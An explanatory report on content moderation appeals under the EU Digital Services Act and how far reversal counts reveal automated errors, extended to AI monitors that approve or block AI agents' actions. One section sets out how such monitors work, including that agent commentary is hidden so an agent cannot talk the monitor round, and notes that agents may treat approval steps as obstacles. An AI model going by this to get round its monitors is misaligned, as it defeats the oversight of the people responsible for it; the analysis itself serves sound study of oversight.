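# What content moderation appeals show about errors in automated oversight, and what they imply for AI monitors of AI agents

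## How automated moderation, appeals and AI monitors work

Content moderation means deciding which posts, videos and accounts may stay on an online platform. Software now does most of this work on the largest platforms. Facebook and Instagram remove millions of posts and accounts every day, most of them automatically, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. People who think a removal was wrong can usually appeal. Users in Europe contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to European Commission figures that Agence Europe reported in February 2026.

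AI monitors, a newer kind of automated oversight, pose a similar problem. Companies now sell AI agents that run commands and change files on a computer. Some of those commands could do damage, so the companies have added a second AI system, the monitor, that checks what the agent is about to do and can block it. Somebody has to decide how readily the monitor should block. Blocking more readily stops more damaging commands but also more harmless work. Platforms have faced this choice with posts for about a decade, and their users have contested the results, so their record may help people who must make the same choice for AI monitors.

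Platforms had long used spam filters, lists of banned words and hash matching, which recognises copies of known illegal images by a digital fingerprint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, dates the wider use of AI to 2017, when Facebook described its "fairly recent" use of the technology against violent extremist content. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that AI flagged 99% of the ISIS and Al Qaida material Facebook took down, and did so before any person saw it. In 2020, the pandemic cut the human moderation workforce while social media use surged, and platforms relied much more on software. EFF argued at the time that this should be temporary, but it has lasted. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a further move to more advanced AI systems, with the right to appeal left in place.

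### One post, from score to dispute

On 18 May 2026, TikTok removed a piece of text posted that day under its rule against harassment and bullying. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), an entry in a public database of such decisions, lists the detection as automated and the decision as "fully automated".

The entry does not explain how the software reached its result, but Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a typical arrangement. A classifier, a machine-learning model that sorts items into categories, predicts whether a post breaks a particular rule. One can think of the prediction as a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the classifier rates a violation as more likely. Based on this score, a separate enforcement system can delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to human reviewers. The system acts when the score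 reaches a threshold. A platform can set several thresholds, such as one for deletion and a lower one for human review. The platform then uses the reviewers' decisions to train the classifier.

An example from Meta shows why the threshold is hard to set. Suppose the software is checking posts against a known misleading image about public health. A screenshot of that image, with a computer's menu bar along the top, contains the same misinformation and should be removed. Another near-copy has two words changed, which makes the headline accurate, so it should stay up. The three images look almost identical to software. Meta says that overly aggressive technology "will remove millions of non-violating posts", while overly lax technology will miss the screenshot.

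EU law requires a platform that removes a post to tell the user what it did, on what grounds, whether it used automation and how to object. TikTok's explanation in the database restates the harassment rule in general terms and discloses the automation, but does not identify the offending words. Public entries also leave out the posts themselves, so outsiders can see which decisions were automated but cannot judge whether they were right, however many entries the database holds.

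Under the regulation, the user can now appeal to the platform, free of charge, for at least six months. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and software alone may not decide it. People who reported a post that the platform left up have the same right to appeal, so complaints can expose content that was wrongly left up as well as content that was wrongly removed.

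An appeal leads to a second review, but the second reviewer shares the platform's policy, training and tools, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta. When a platform reverses a decision, it admits that it misapplied its own standard. The reversal doesn't test the standard itself, and no number of appeals will correct a misreading that the whole organisation shares. EFF's July 2026 recommendations call for human moderators to decide appeals and for users to be able to supply context that the first decision lacked.

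A user who distrusts the platform's review can take the dispute to an outside body, which a national regulator certifies and which must be independent of both platforms and users. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and if the platform loses, it pays the body's fees. The body must decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases. According to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, the user need not try the internal appeal first. The weakness is that the decisions do not bind the platform, as stated in *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, a guide by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The user can still go to court at any stage.

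### The two errors and how to measure them

A moderation system makes a false positive when it acts against a harmless item, and a false negative, or miss, when it lets a violating item through. The invented counts below show both errors for a classifier that scores 10,000 posts, of which 200 break the rules and 9,800 do not. The two columns compare the results of removing every post that scores at least 0.9 with the results of removing every post that scores at least 0.6.

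| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 120 | 180 |
| Violating posts left up (false negatives) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless posts removed (false positives) | 40 | 490 |
| Harmless posts left up | 9,760 | 9,310 |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 10% |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| Precision | 75% | 27% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system acts against, which is 40 of 9,800 at the higher threshold. The false negative rate is the share of violating items that it lets through, here 80 of 200. Recall is the share of violating items that it catches, so recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%. Precision is the share of the system's interventions that were correct. At the higher threshold, the platform removed 160 posts, 120 of them correctly, so its precision was 75%.

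Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 catches 60 more violating posts and removes 450 more harmless ones. Moving the threshold cannot reduce missed violations and wrongful removals at once, because it only changes where the same list of scores is cut. Reducing both requires a better classifier or better review of doubtful cases. Platforms do move their thresholds. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* recounts Zuckerberg's January 2025 announcement that Meta's filters would require "much higher confidence" before removing content.

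Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that violate the rules, which the platform does not control. In the example, the base rate is 2%. If it falls to 0.2%, only 20 of the 10,000 posts break the rules. With the same classifier, threshold and two error rates as in the first column, the system now removes 12 violating posts and about 41 harmless ones, so precision drops from 75% to 23%. When violations are rare, even a very small false positive rate can produce more wrongful removals than correct ones.

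Readers of platform reports need to distinguish these measures, because the same 40 wrongful removals can be reported as a false positive rate of 0.4% or as an error rate of 25% among removals. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is even more misleading. It is 98.8% at the higher threshold, but a system that never removed anything would score 98%.

Appeals add two measures. Suppose the users behind 30 of the 160 removals appeal and 18 win. The overturn rate, reversals divided by appeals decided, is 60%. The reversal share, reversals divided by all decisions, is 11%. Neither equals the true share of wrongful removals, 25%, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those affected.

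### The law behind the record

Much of the public record exists because of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 15 requires a report at least once a year, with the number of complaints and reversals and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools.
- Article 17 requires a statement of reasons to the user for each restriction of content or an account.
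- Article 20 requires an internal appeals system.
- Article 21 entitles users to take a dispute to a certified outside body.

Article 24 requires platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public database that the Commission runs. Small companies are exempt from most of these duties. The very largest platforms have extra duties, including reports every six months and an independent audit every year.

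Platforms were using automated moderation before the EU began collecting public data on it. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the DSA's transparency database opened in September 2023, and for the first years platforms' reports varied widely in format and categories. A common template took effect in July 2025, and the first reports to follow it came out in February 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) explains that the new reports must give accuracy, precision and recall for automated moderation. Figures reported in the same format may still not measure the same thing. Agarwal and colleagues object that the DSA doesn't define "accuracy" or require platforms to declare a target in advance, so there may be no standard for judging a published figure.

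### AI agents and their monitors

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 such products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for four properties: the system works with little supervision, pursues goals that take several steps, changes things through software tools, and copes with loosely specified tasks. They also note that an agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad output often does damage only when a person acts on it.

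In this report, a monitor is an AI system that examines what another AI system does and can flag or block it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the one in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Fixed rules let through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, along with edits inside the user's project folder. Most other actions must pass the monitor before they run. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic strips out the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision. A quick check, tuned to err on the side of blocking, either allows the action or flags it. If it flags the action, a slower check reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three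 blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to the user.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", that is, old parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the copies on the remote server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A monitor that blocks the command is right if the user meant only the local copies, but the block is a false positive if the user did mean the remote ones. The monitor cannot tell which is true from the command alone, just as a moderator often cannot tell from the words of a post whether it is harassment or a joke between friends.

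OpenAI's Codex similarly uses a separate agent to approve or deny any action that would reach outside a closed-off working area. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two agents are separate because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced automated checks as the default for most individual and team subscribers from August, and an October update extended them to most of the company's Claude apps.

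AI monitors and content moderation systems make similar decisions. A monitor blocks dangerous actions where a moderation system removes violating posts, and the threshold works the same way in both. They differ much more in what happens next. A monitor's second check happens before the action runs, without anyone requesting it, and the closest equivalent to an appeal is a user overriding a block. OpenAI tracks these overrides, but no law requires a public record of them like the one the DSA created for posts, so the moderation record is worth studying despite the differences. The evidence comes in several kinds that measure different things, and only the tests in the last row below measure AI monitors directly.

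| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Counts of successful appeals | At least how many removals were wrong by the platform's own standard? |
| Reversal rates | How often do platforms change their decisions, and for which kinds of content? |
| Published accuracy figures | How well does the automation perform by the platform's own measurements? |
| Decisions of outside reviewers | Do people who do not work for the platform reach the same result? |
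| Changes in the degree of automation | What happens to wrongful removals and misses when a platform automates more, or less? |
| Tests on content with known answers | How large are both error rates, including misses that nobody reported? |
| Tests of AI monitors | How often do monitors block harmless actions and let dangerous ones run? |

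## What a count of successful appeals can and cannot prove

Suppose a platform's software removes 1,000,000 posts in a month, and 50,000 of those removals are wrong. Of the people whose posts were wrongly removed, 20% appeal, compared with 2% of the people whose posts broke the rules. The platform receives 29,000 appeals and, if its reviewers make no mistakes, grants 10,000 of them. Its overturn rate is then 34% and its reversal share is 1%, although 5% of the removals were wrong.

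If only 0.5% of the rule-breakers appeal, the platform still reverses 10,000 removals but receives just 14,750 appeals. The overturn rate rises to 68%, even though the software has made exactly the same mistakes as before. The last column of the table shows a more worrying possibility, in which wrongful removals double but the people affected are half as likely to appeal, so the published rates barely change.

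| | Starting case | Fewer rule-breakers appeal | Twice the errors, half the appeal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of wrongly affected people who appeal | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of rule-breakers who appeal | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Appeals | 29,000 | 14,750 | 28,000 |
| Reversals | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overturn rate | 34% | 68% | 36% |
| Reversal share | 1% | 1% | 1% |
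| True share of wrongful removals | 5% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but an experiment on Reddit produced a similar effect. Volunteer moderators there can ban people from a community, and banned people can write to them to appeal. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) randomly split 880 people appealing bans from r/pics, a picture-sharing community, into two groups. Under the usual procedure, moderators saw all 438 appeals and granted 48, or 11%. The other 442 people first had to fill in a form about the rule they had broken and how they would behave in future. The form typically took about five minutes, but only 131 people completed it. Moderators granted 42 of those appeals, or 32%. The form nearly tripled the overturn rate, even though random assignment should have made the original bans about equally sound in both groups.

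YouTube's copyright system shows how much the share of disputes that succeed can differ from the share of all claims that are successfully disputed. Content ID automatically matches uploaded videos against material that copyright holders have registered. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, uploaders disputed 0.54% of the automated claims that year, and over 65% of all disputes ended in the uploader's favour. Uploaders therefore won disputes over only about 0.35% of automated claims. Neither figure is the share of claims that were wrong, because more than 99% of claims were never disputed and so never reviewed. Uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims, about twice the automated rate. People may make mistaken claims more often than the software does, or uploaders may just be more willing to dispute manual claims.

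Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases that person. If the judge orders detention, nobody finds out whether it was necessary, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. In moderation, which cases have known outcomes depends largely on which users decide to appeal.

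The paper's remedy, called contraction, uses differences between human decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have detained, so the outcomes of some doubtful cases are known. This method is hard to apply to a platform where one classifier with one threshold judges every post. Statisticians are still working on the general problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer methods, tested in criminal justice, and explains that the problem is difficult because the available data come from the same decision system that one wants to improve.

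### Reversals as a minimum

Agarwal and colleagues propose using appeals to set a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals, rather than to estimate the error rate. Every removal reversed because it was wrong counts toward the number of wrongful removals, F, so the number of such reversals, R, cannot exceed F, no matter who chose to appeal or why. In all three columns of the table above, 10,000 reversals establish that the platform made at least 10,000 wrongful removals, though the real number is far higher in each.

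A minimum count of errors is useful when it can be compared with a stated target. Suppose the platform has declared in advance that at least 97% of its removals will be correct. In the paper's example, it removes 1,000,000 posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals. The target allowed for at most 30,000 wrongful removals, so the platform has missed it even if the other 953,000 removals were all correct. Showing this requires neither a sample nor an estimate of how many people did not appeal. The same reasoning would apply to justified overrides of an AI monitor's blocks, if anyone published them.

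The platform also doesn't need to wait for all the appeals to come in, because later appeals can only add to the count. In the example, the count passes 30,000 when about 64% of the reversals have arrived. For a worse system, with 150,000 reversals in total, it would pass 30,000 at 20%. The platform can check the count repeatedly without correcting for the extra chances of a false alarm, as statisticians normally must, because a count that has passed the budget can't drop back below it.

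For the conclusion to hold, several things must be true of the records:

- Every reversal in the count belongs to a removal in the group under study. A platform that sets July's reversals against July's removals breaks this condition, because some of those reversals undo removals from June.
- The platform counts each reversed removal only once.
- The second reviewer works from the same evidence as the software, under the same version of the policy, and requires the same degree of certainty.
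- The reviewer is right to reverse the decision.
- The target applies to this particular group of removals, and the platform set it before seeing any results.

The condition about evidence makes "wrongful" narrower than an ordinary reader would expect. If a user explains that an insult was a joke between friends and the platform restores the post, Agarwal and colleagues treat that as a new decision and leave it out of the count. To the user, the platform still removed a harmless post. Improving appeals by letting people supply missing context may therefore produce more reversals that the method must exclude.

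### How many reversals are real admissions of error?

No large appeals process will meet these conditions perfectly. Some reviewers will grant appeals by mistake, and some platforms will restore posts out of goodwill or because the policy has changed. Agarwal and colleagues write ε for the share of counted reversals that are not genuine admissions of error. The minimum value of F is then (1 − ε)R.

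A finding is overturned only if ε exceeds a break-even value of 1 − bD/R, where D is the number of removals and b is the error budget. In the example, this value is 1 − 30,000/47,000, or 36.2%, so the platform could reject the finding only by arguing that more than 36.2% of the appeals it granted were undeserved. The paper recommends publishing the break-even value with any finding so that readers can judge whether so many undeserved reversals are plausible.

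An appeal can succeed even when the original decision was correct. The Reddit moderators often treated an appeal as a request for a second chance. One told Atreja and colleagues that it was enough for a banned person to know the guidelines and be willing to follow them. A moderator can lift a ban on those grounds without thinking it was a mistake, so ε in that community may well have been far above 36%. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* explains that uploaders win some disputes because the copyright holder lets the deadline pass. The published total doesn't separate those cases from the ones in which the copyright holder withdrew the claim, and a holder may withdraw a claim only because it isn't worth pursuing.

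The margin also shrinks quickly as the number of reversals approaches the budget. With 31,000 reversals instead of 47,000, the break-even value would be 3.2%, and ordinary sloppiness in the appeals process could account for the whole excess. The platform would then have to measure ε, which it could do by asking reviewers to judge a sample of granted appeals again, under the original standard and without knowing the earlier result. A platform-wide average would not be enough, because reviewers may grant appeals much more freely for spam, say, than for threats.

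The method therefore works best where the appeals process is strict and there are far more reversals than the target allows. Platforms in the EU reverse enough decisions for the method to be useful, but a total across all platforms can't show whether any one of them met its target.

### A ceiling on recall

User reports set a similar upper limit on recall. If someone reports a post that the platform left up, and the platform then removes it on the same evidence and under the same policy, the platform has confirmed a miss. The true number of misses is at least the number confirmed, C, so if T is the number of correct removals, recall is at most T/(T + C).

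Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and later confirms that it missed 140,000 violations. Even if every removal was correct, its recall is at most 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7%, so it has broken any promise to catch 95% of violations. A platform cannot have met a 95% target if its confirmed misses exceed about 5.3% of its removals.

Some of these corrections will not be real misses either, and the paper uses a separate symbol, δ (delta), for their share. By the same arithmetic as before, the finding in this example would hold unless δ were more than 62%.

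The ceiling has an advantage over the minimum for wrongful removals, because each confirmed miss lowers the ceiling a little, even if very few people report anything, whereas reversals contradict a target only once they exceed the number of errors it allows. But the ceiling is also easier to get wrong, because T has to include every correct removal of that kind of content, whichever part of the platform made it. If the million removals came from one classifier, and a separate clean-up had correctly removed another two million posts of the same kind, recall could be as high as 3,000,000/3,140,000, or 95.5%, and the accusation would no longer hold. Large platforms often have several such systems, so anyone who calculates the ceiling must first list them all.

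### Why the absence of a contradiction proves nothing

If the platform in the table's starting case has an error budget of 3%, its 50,000 wrongful removals exceed the 30,000 allowed. But its reversals come to only 1% of removals, so the check finds nothing wrong. Agarwal and colleagues insist that such a result should be reported as "no contradiction detected" and never as showing that the platform is within its budget.

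In some cases the check could not have found a problem. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can't exceed 2%, so the software will pass a check against a 3% budget however bad it is. The paper proposes that platforms label such results "uninformative", using a cut-off they announce before looking at the data.

Schwemer (2024) instead suggests estimating the share of errors that nobody appealed. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with their own method, though both start from the fact that complaints understate the number of errors. Schwemer's approach would give the total number of wrongful removals, which is what most people care about, but the total depends almost entirely on the estimate. In the starting case, someone who correctly assumed that 20% of wrongly affected people appeal would calculate 50,000 wrongful removals from 10,000 reversals. Someone who assumed 40% would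 get 25,000, and someone who assumed 10% would get 100,000. To find the right percentage, the platform would have to review a sample of the removals that nobody appealed, and that review would measure the errors directly anyway.

A platform that wants to know its error rate has to sample posts. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) sets out how to do this for precision and recall. Precision is easier to estimate, since reviewers only need to re-judge a random selection of removed posts. For recall, they must also find violations among the posts that stayed up. If two posts in a thousand break a rule, reviewers would have to read about 500 random posts to find a single violation. Wei and colleagues therefore use stratified sampling. A classifier first sorts the posts into groups by how suspicious they look, reviewers sample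 each group, and the calculation weights the groups by their true size. In simulations, estimating recall this way took much less work, and the paper also applies the method to part of Reddit.

Samples avoid the problem of who appeals, though the people judging them may still share the platform's mistakes.

### Comparing appeals with an audit

Many platforms already audit their removals internally by having experts re-judge a sample, and they report the resulting precision. Successful appeals seem to offer a natural check on that result. Suppose an audit concludes with 97.5% confidence that a platform made at most 25,000 wrongful removals, but the platform has already reversed 30,000 removals on appeal. This might suggest that moderation is worse than the platform thought.

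Agarwal and colleagues say that they built this check first and that it does not work. Genuine reversals can't outnumber wrongful removals, so they can exceed the audit's maximum for wrongful removals only if that maximum is too low. A sound audit sets the maximum too low at most 2.5% of the time, however good or bad the platform's moderation is. If the true number of wrongful removals rises from 20,000 to 200,000, a sound audit's new maximum will be above 200,000 in all but a few cases. The reversals will then remain below the maximum, and the check will not raise an alarm even though wrongful removals have increased tenfold.

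A target declared in advance doesn't have this weakness, because it stays put when the software gets worse.

An alarm from the audit comparison is still worth investigating. The sample may have been unrepresentative by chance, or the auditors and the appeal reviewers may have applied different standards. According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that the two counts cover different sets of removals, for instance because the list of restored posts includes some that the platform put back in bulk after a software fault. That would be a serious defect in the records, but it would not show that the software's decisions had become less accurate. A platform that runs the comparison on many kinds of content should also expect some alarms by chance. With 100 independent comparisons, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is 92%.

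### The platform controls the count

The paper's three authors all work for Meta, which runs some of the platforms that such a check would cover. That doesn't affect the algebra, which anyone can verify. But the paper contains no data, so it leaves open whether any real platform's reversals would exceed a sensible error budget. It concedes that the check on removals would be of little use if reversals were far below the budget everywhere. It also says that records from a single past period, for one kind of content, would be enough to test the practical assumptions.

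The paper acknowledges that the easiest way for a platform to pass is to grant fewer appeals. If the platform in the example had granted 23,500 instead of 47,000, its reversals would have been 2.35% of removals, under the 3% budget, and 23,500 more people would have lost their appeals. A fall in reversals is therefore not good news until someone has explained it. The platform also decides how to group its removals and how long to wait for appeals, and it could choose settings that make a finding less likely, so the paper argues that someone outside the platform should fix them in advance. By default, though, it lets the platform state an assumption about ε and publish the break-even value.

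If the whole organisation shares a misreading, these checks also fail, because appeals reverse fewer decisions while the audit still shows high precision. Appeals granted by mistake raise the count instead, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

The protection is also weaker where people seldom appeal, because a platform can make many mistakes there before reversals reveal them. The Reddit form was in English, and Atreja and colleagues warn that this may have discouraged people with a different first language from using it. If so, their wrongful bans would be missing from the count of reversals. Agarwal and colleagues therefore rule out using their method as evidence that a platform treats different groups fairly.

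### What a platform would have to publish

For outsiders to run these checks, a platform would have to publish the following for each kind of content:

- which policy, language, market, part of the service, moderation system and period the figures cover, with each reversal assigned to the period of the original removal
- the number of removals, and how many of them users could appeal
- the number of reversals and of confirmed misses
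- a target, the date on which the platform set it, a statement that it did not derive the target from appeals, and whether the target applies to this period or is only a long-term goal
- the source of each accuracy figure, such as a sample or the complaint record
- the assumed values of ε and δ, with the break-even values for any finding
- the cut-off below which a result counts as uninformative, and the result itself

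The target is the main item on this list that EU law doesn't yet require, and Agarwal and colleagues expect objections to requiring it. A platform that would be embarrassed to miss its target will be tempted to choose one it can't miss. They answer that the platform should have to publish the target its managers use internally and explain any change. This would help only if someone could check what the internal target was.

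The source of an accuracy figure matters because a platform might calculate it from appeals. Appeals could then never contradict the figure, and every rejected appeal would improve it. Sekwenz, Wagner and De Bruijn (2025) found in *From Reports to Reality* that Instagram gave an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4% as its measure of accuracy, while TikTok gave an "error rate" of 1.4%. These two numbers don't show which platform's software makes fewer mistakes.

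Even the basic counts can be unreliable. Sekwenz and colleagues compared the account terminations in Instagram's transparency reports with those in the EU's public database. For the third reporting period, the report listed 18.0 million and the database 12.6 million. For the fourth, the report listed 18.5 million and the database 23.7 million. Suppose Instagram had promised an error rate of no more than 3% and had reversed 600,000 terminations in the fourth period. That would be 3.2% of the terminations in its report, which is over the limit, but 2.5% of those in the database, which is within it.

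## How often platforms reverse their own decisions

Users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of all moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law, so most of the reversed decisions were ones a platform had made under its own rules.

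The Commission did not break the total down by platform, and reversal rates vary widely around the average. Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* tabulates the platforms' reports for July to December 2025. In that period, the online marketplace SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that people complained about, while YouTube reversed 9.6%. Apple granted 8 of 370 account appeals, according to *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* (Rijo, 2026).

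The very large platforms that disclosed outcomes for that half-year reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, or 39.1%. If YouTube had received twice as many complaints and reversed the same share, this overall rate would have fallen to about 35% without any platform changing how it moderates. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes, so the overall rate with those included could be anywhere from 28% to 56%.

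### Five social platforms in late 2025

The table combines Maynard's complaint figures with the decision counts collected in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The first column counts decisions that platforms reported making on their own initiative under their own rules, which are the vast majority. The last column divides the same reversals by the number of decisions the platforms sent to the EU's public database, which should be about the same as the number in the first column. The reversal counts are approximate because they are calculated from rounded rates.

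| July to December 2025 | Decisions reported | Complaints decided | Reversals | Overturn rate | Reversal share (reports) | Reversal share (database) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 7.1 million | 46.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 227.7 million | 15.3 million | 5.5 million | 35.7% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| YouTube, including ads | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 0.67 million | 9.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
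| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.13 million | 0.015 million | 11.8% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

Facebook and Instagram share a row because Meta moderates both with the same staff, guidelines and systems. One had an overturn rate of 39.9% and the other 30.1%. The higher rate appears to be Instagram's, since Maynard names it before Facebook among the services with the most complaints.

The overturn rate depends heavily on who complains, so Maynard goes too far in calling it the "closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". Snapchat has a higher overturn rate than YouTube but reversed a much smaller share of its decisions, because people complained about fewer than 1% of them, compared with about 9% of YouTube's. YouTube also suspended 1.5 million people for repeatedly filing plainly unfounded complaints, over 90% of all such suspensions by very large platforms. Its low overturn rate may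 therefore reflect a large number of unfounded complaints, or an unusually strict view of what counts as unfounded.

The number of decisions is no more reliable than the number of complaints. Snapchat's reversal share is eight times as high when calculated from the database's total as from the total in Snapchat's own report, and *Disarranged Harmonization* could not establish which source is closer to the truth. Platforms also change what they count. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. The trade publication Global Dating Insights reported a total of 112 million for the second half, which included comments for the first time. Such a change can sharply lower the reversal share even if the platform makes as many mistakes as before.

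The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) said the common template would make it easy to compare the number of decisions across platforms. The Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* reports that platforms and officials were still discussing data quality and inconsistencies between the reports and the database nine months later.

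Maynard's figures also count reversals by when the platform decided the complaint, not when it made the original decision. They cover complaints decided between July and December. Users have at least six months to appeal, so some of those complaints concerned decisions from the spring, and platforms will have reversed some of the autumn's decisions only in 2026. The two effects roughly cancel out when volumes are steady, but a platform that doubled its removals in December would look more accurate than it was. Most of the largest platforms published another round of reports in August 2026, after Maynard made the table.

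With those reservations, we can still treat the reversal counts as a minimum number of errors. If TikTok had promised to get 98% of its reported decisions right, its reversals would show that it had broken the promise, unless more than about 27% of them were not admissions of error. For the same promise from Facebook and Instagram together, the threshold would be about 17%. The decisions include some made by people rather than software. Snapchat's reversals could not have contradicted such a promise, because they would have stayed below 1% of its reported decisions even if it had granted every complaint.

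### Appeals from people who reported a post

Maynard's totals combine complaints from users whose posts or accounts the platform restricted with complaints from people whose reports it rejected. The first kind can reveal false positives, and the second can reveal violations the platform missed.

Automattic, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, publishes separate figures for appeals from affected users and from people who reported content. In the second half of 2025, it approved 3,488 appeals from affected users and rejected 3,935, an overturn rate of 47% excluding duplicates. Reporters submitted 153 appeals, and Automattic classed 144 of them as invalid because they did not contest an earlier decision. It approved one of the other nine.

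Tumblr is small, and people who report posts on other platforms may be more persistent. Still, someone who has lost an account has a much stronger reason to appeal than someone who reported an offensive post. If the pattern is similar elsewhere, nearly all of the EU's 50 million reversals concern content or accounts that platforms had restricted, and the appeals record contains very little about violations they missed. With only one confirmed miss in six months, Tumblr's appeals data barely limit how high its recall could be.

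### Differences between rules

Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists worldwide appeals for the second half of 2025 by type of rule, but only appeals against locked accounts. The last column of the table below shows how much of Snap's enforcement under each rule began with automated detection rather than a user's report. That column includes enforcement against content as well as accounts.

| Rule | Appeals | Accounts reinstated | Overturn rate | Enforcement begun by automated detection |
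|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 14,368 | 3,269 | 22.8% | 49% |
| Weapons | 58,036 | 9,316 | 16.1% | 73% |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | 130,139 | 8,421 | 6.5% | 38% |
| Drugs | 116,979 | 6,937 | 5.9% | 77% |
| Sexual content | 126,791 | 3,316 | 2.6% | 27% |
| Hate speech | 2,641 | 51 | 1.9% | 2% |
| Harassment and bullying | 3,274 | 56 | 1.7% | 2% |
| All rules, including others | 471,892 | 31,951 | 6.8% | 34% |

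The overturn rate for spam is 13 times the rate for harassment. Automated detection doesn't clearly explain why rates differ between rules. Software starts most of the weapons cases and very few of the harassment and hate speech cases, but it starts an even larger share of the drugs cases, and Snap reversed only 6% of those. A person may also review what the software finds before Snap locks the account. Other possible explanations are that reviewers are stricter about some rules or that some rules attract more hopeless appeals.

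The low reversal rate for hate speech also appears in European data. Snap received 465 appeals from EU users and reinstated 11 accounts (2.4%), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Snapchat's hate speech moderation report*.

Snap's page of EU figures, *Avrupa Birliği* (2026), follows the same decisions from enforcement to appeal for one rule, the one against child sexual abuse imagery. In 2025, Snap's scanning for this imagery led to 61,774 enforcement actions against EU users. Users appealed 12,246 of them, about one in five, and Snap reversed 1,012. The overturn rate was therefore 8.3% of appeals, and the reversal share was 1.6% of all the actions. The reversal share may still rise because some users could still appeal when Snap compiled the figures. A mistake here means wrongly linking someone to child abuse imagery, so even 1.6% would be a serious error rate.

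### Reversals that do not admit an error

Not all of those 1,012 reversals were necessarily mistakes. Snap explains that it also overturns enforcement that was correct at the time if its policy has changed by the time it reviews the appeal. There are several other reasons why a platform may reverse a decision that was right on the evidence and rules it had:

- The user supplies new context. Someone whose account a platform closed for being under age might send proof of age, for example.
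- The reviewer shows goodwill, as the Reddit moderators did when they gave banned people a second chance.
- The user fixes the problem. A merchant might add missing safety information to a product page and get the listing back.
- The other party to a dispute gives up or doesn't reply, which is common in copyright cases.

Google Shopping's overturn rate was 90.3% and Amazon's was 67.1%. Marketplaces may reverse so many decisions partly because sellers corrected their listings. Maynard interprets the rates as a sign that many of the products turned out to be acceptable on a second look, which would make the original removals mistakes. The totals fit either explanation, so a regulator would need the recorded reason for each reversal to tell them apart.

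How much context users can supply depends on the appeals process. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not given users a proper way to challenge moderation decisions (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). One of its concerns was that users found it hard to explain or support their case. Meta has since offered changes for Facebook and Instagram. *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*, published by the Commission on 30 November 2026, announced that these are now binding and that Meta has four months to carry them out. If users can then explain themselves better, Meta may well reverse more decisions in 2027 even if its software makes no more mistakes than before.

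Other platforms besides Meta probably have weak appeals processes too. Complaint handling was among the duties that drew the most negative opinions from the platforms' independent auditors, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*.

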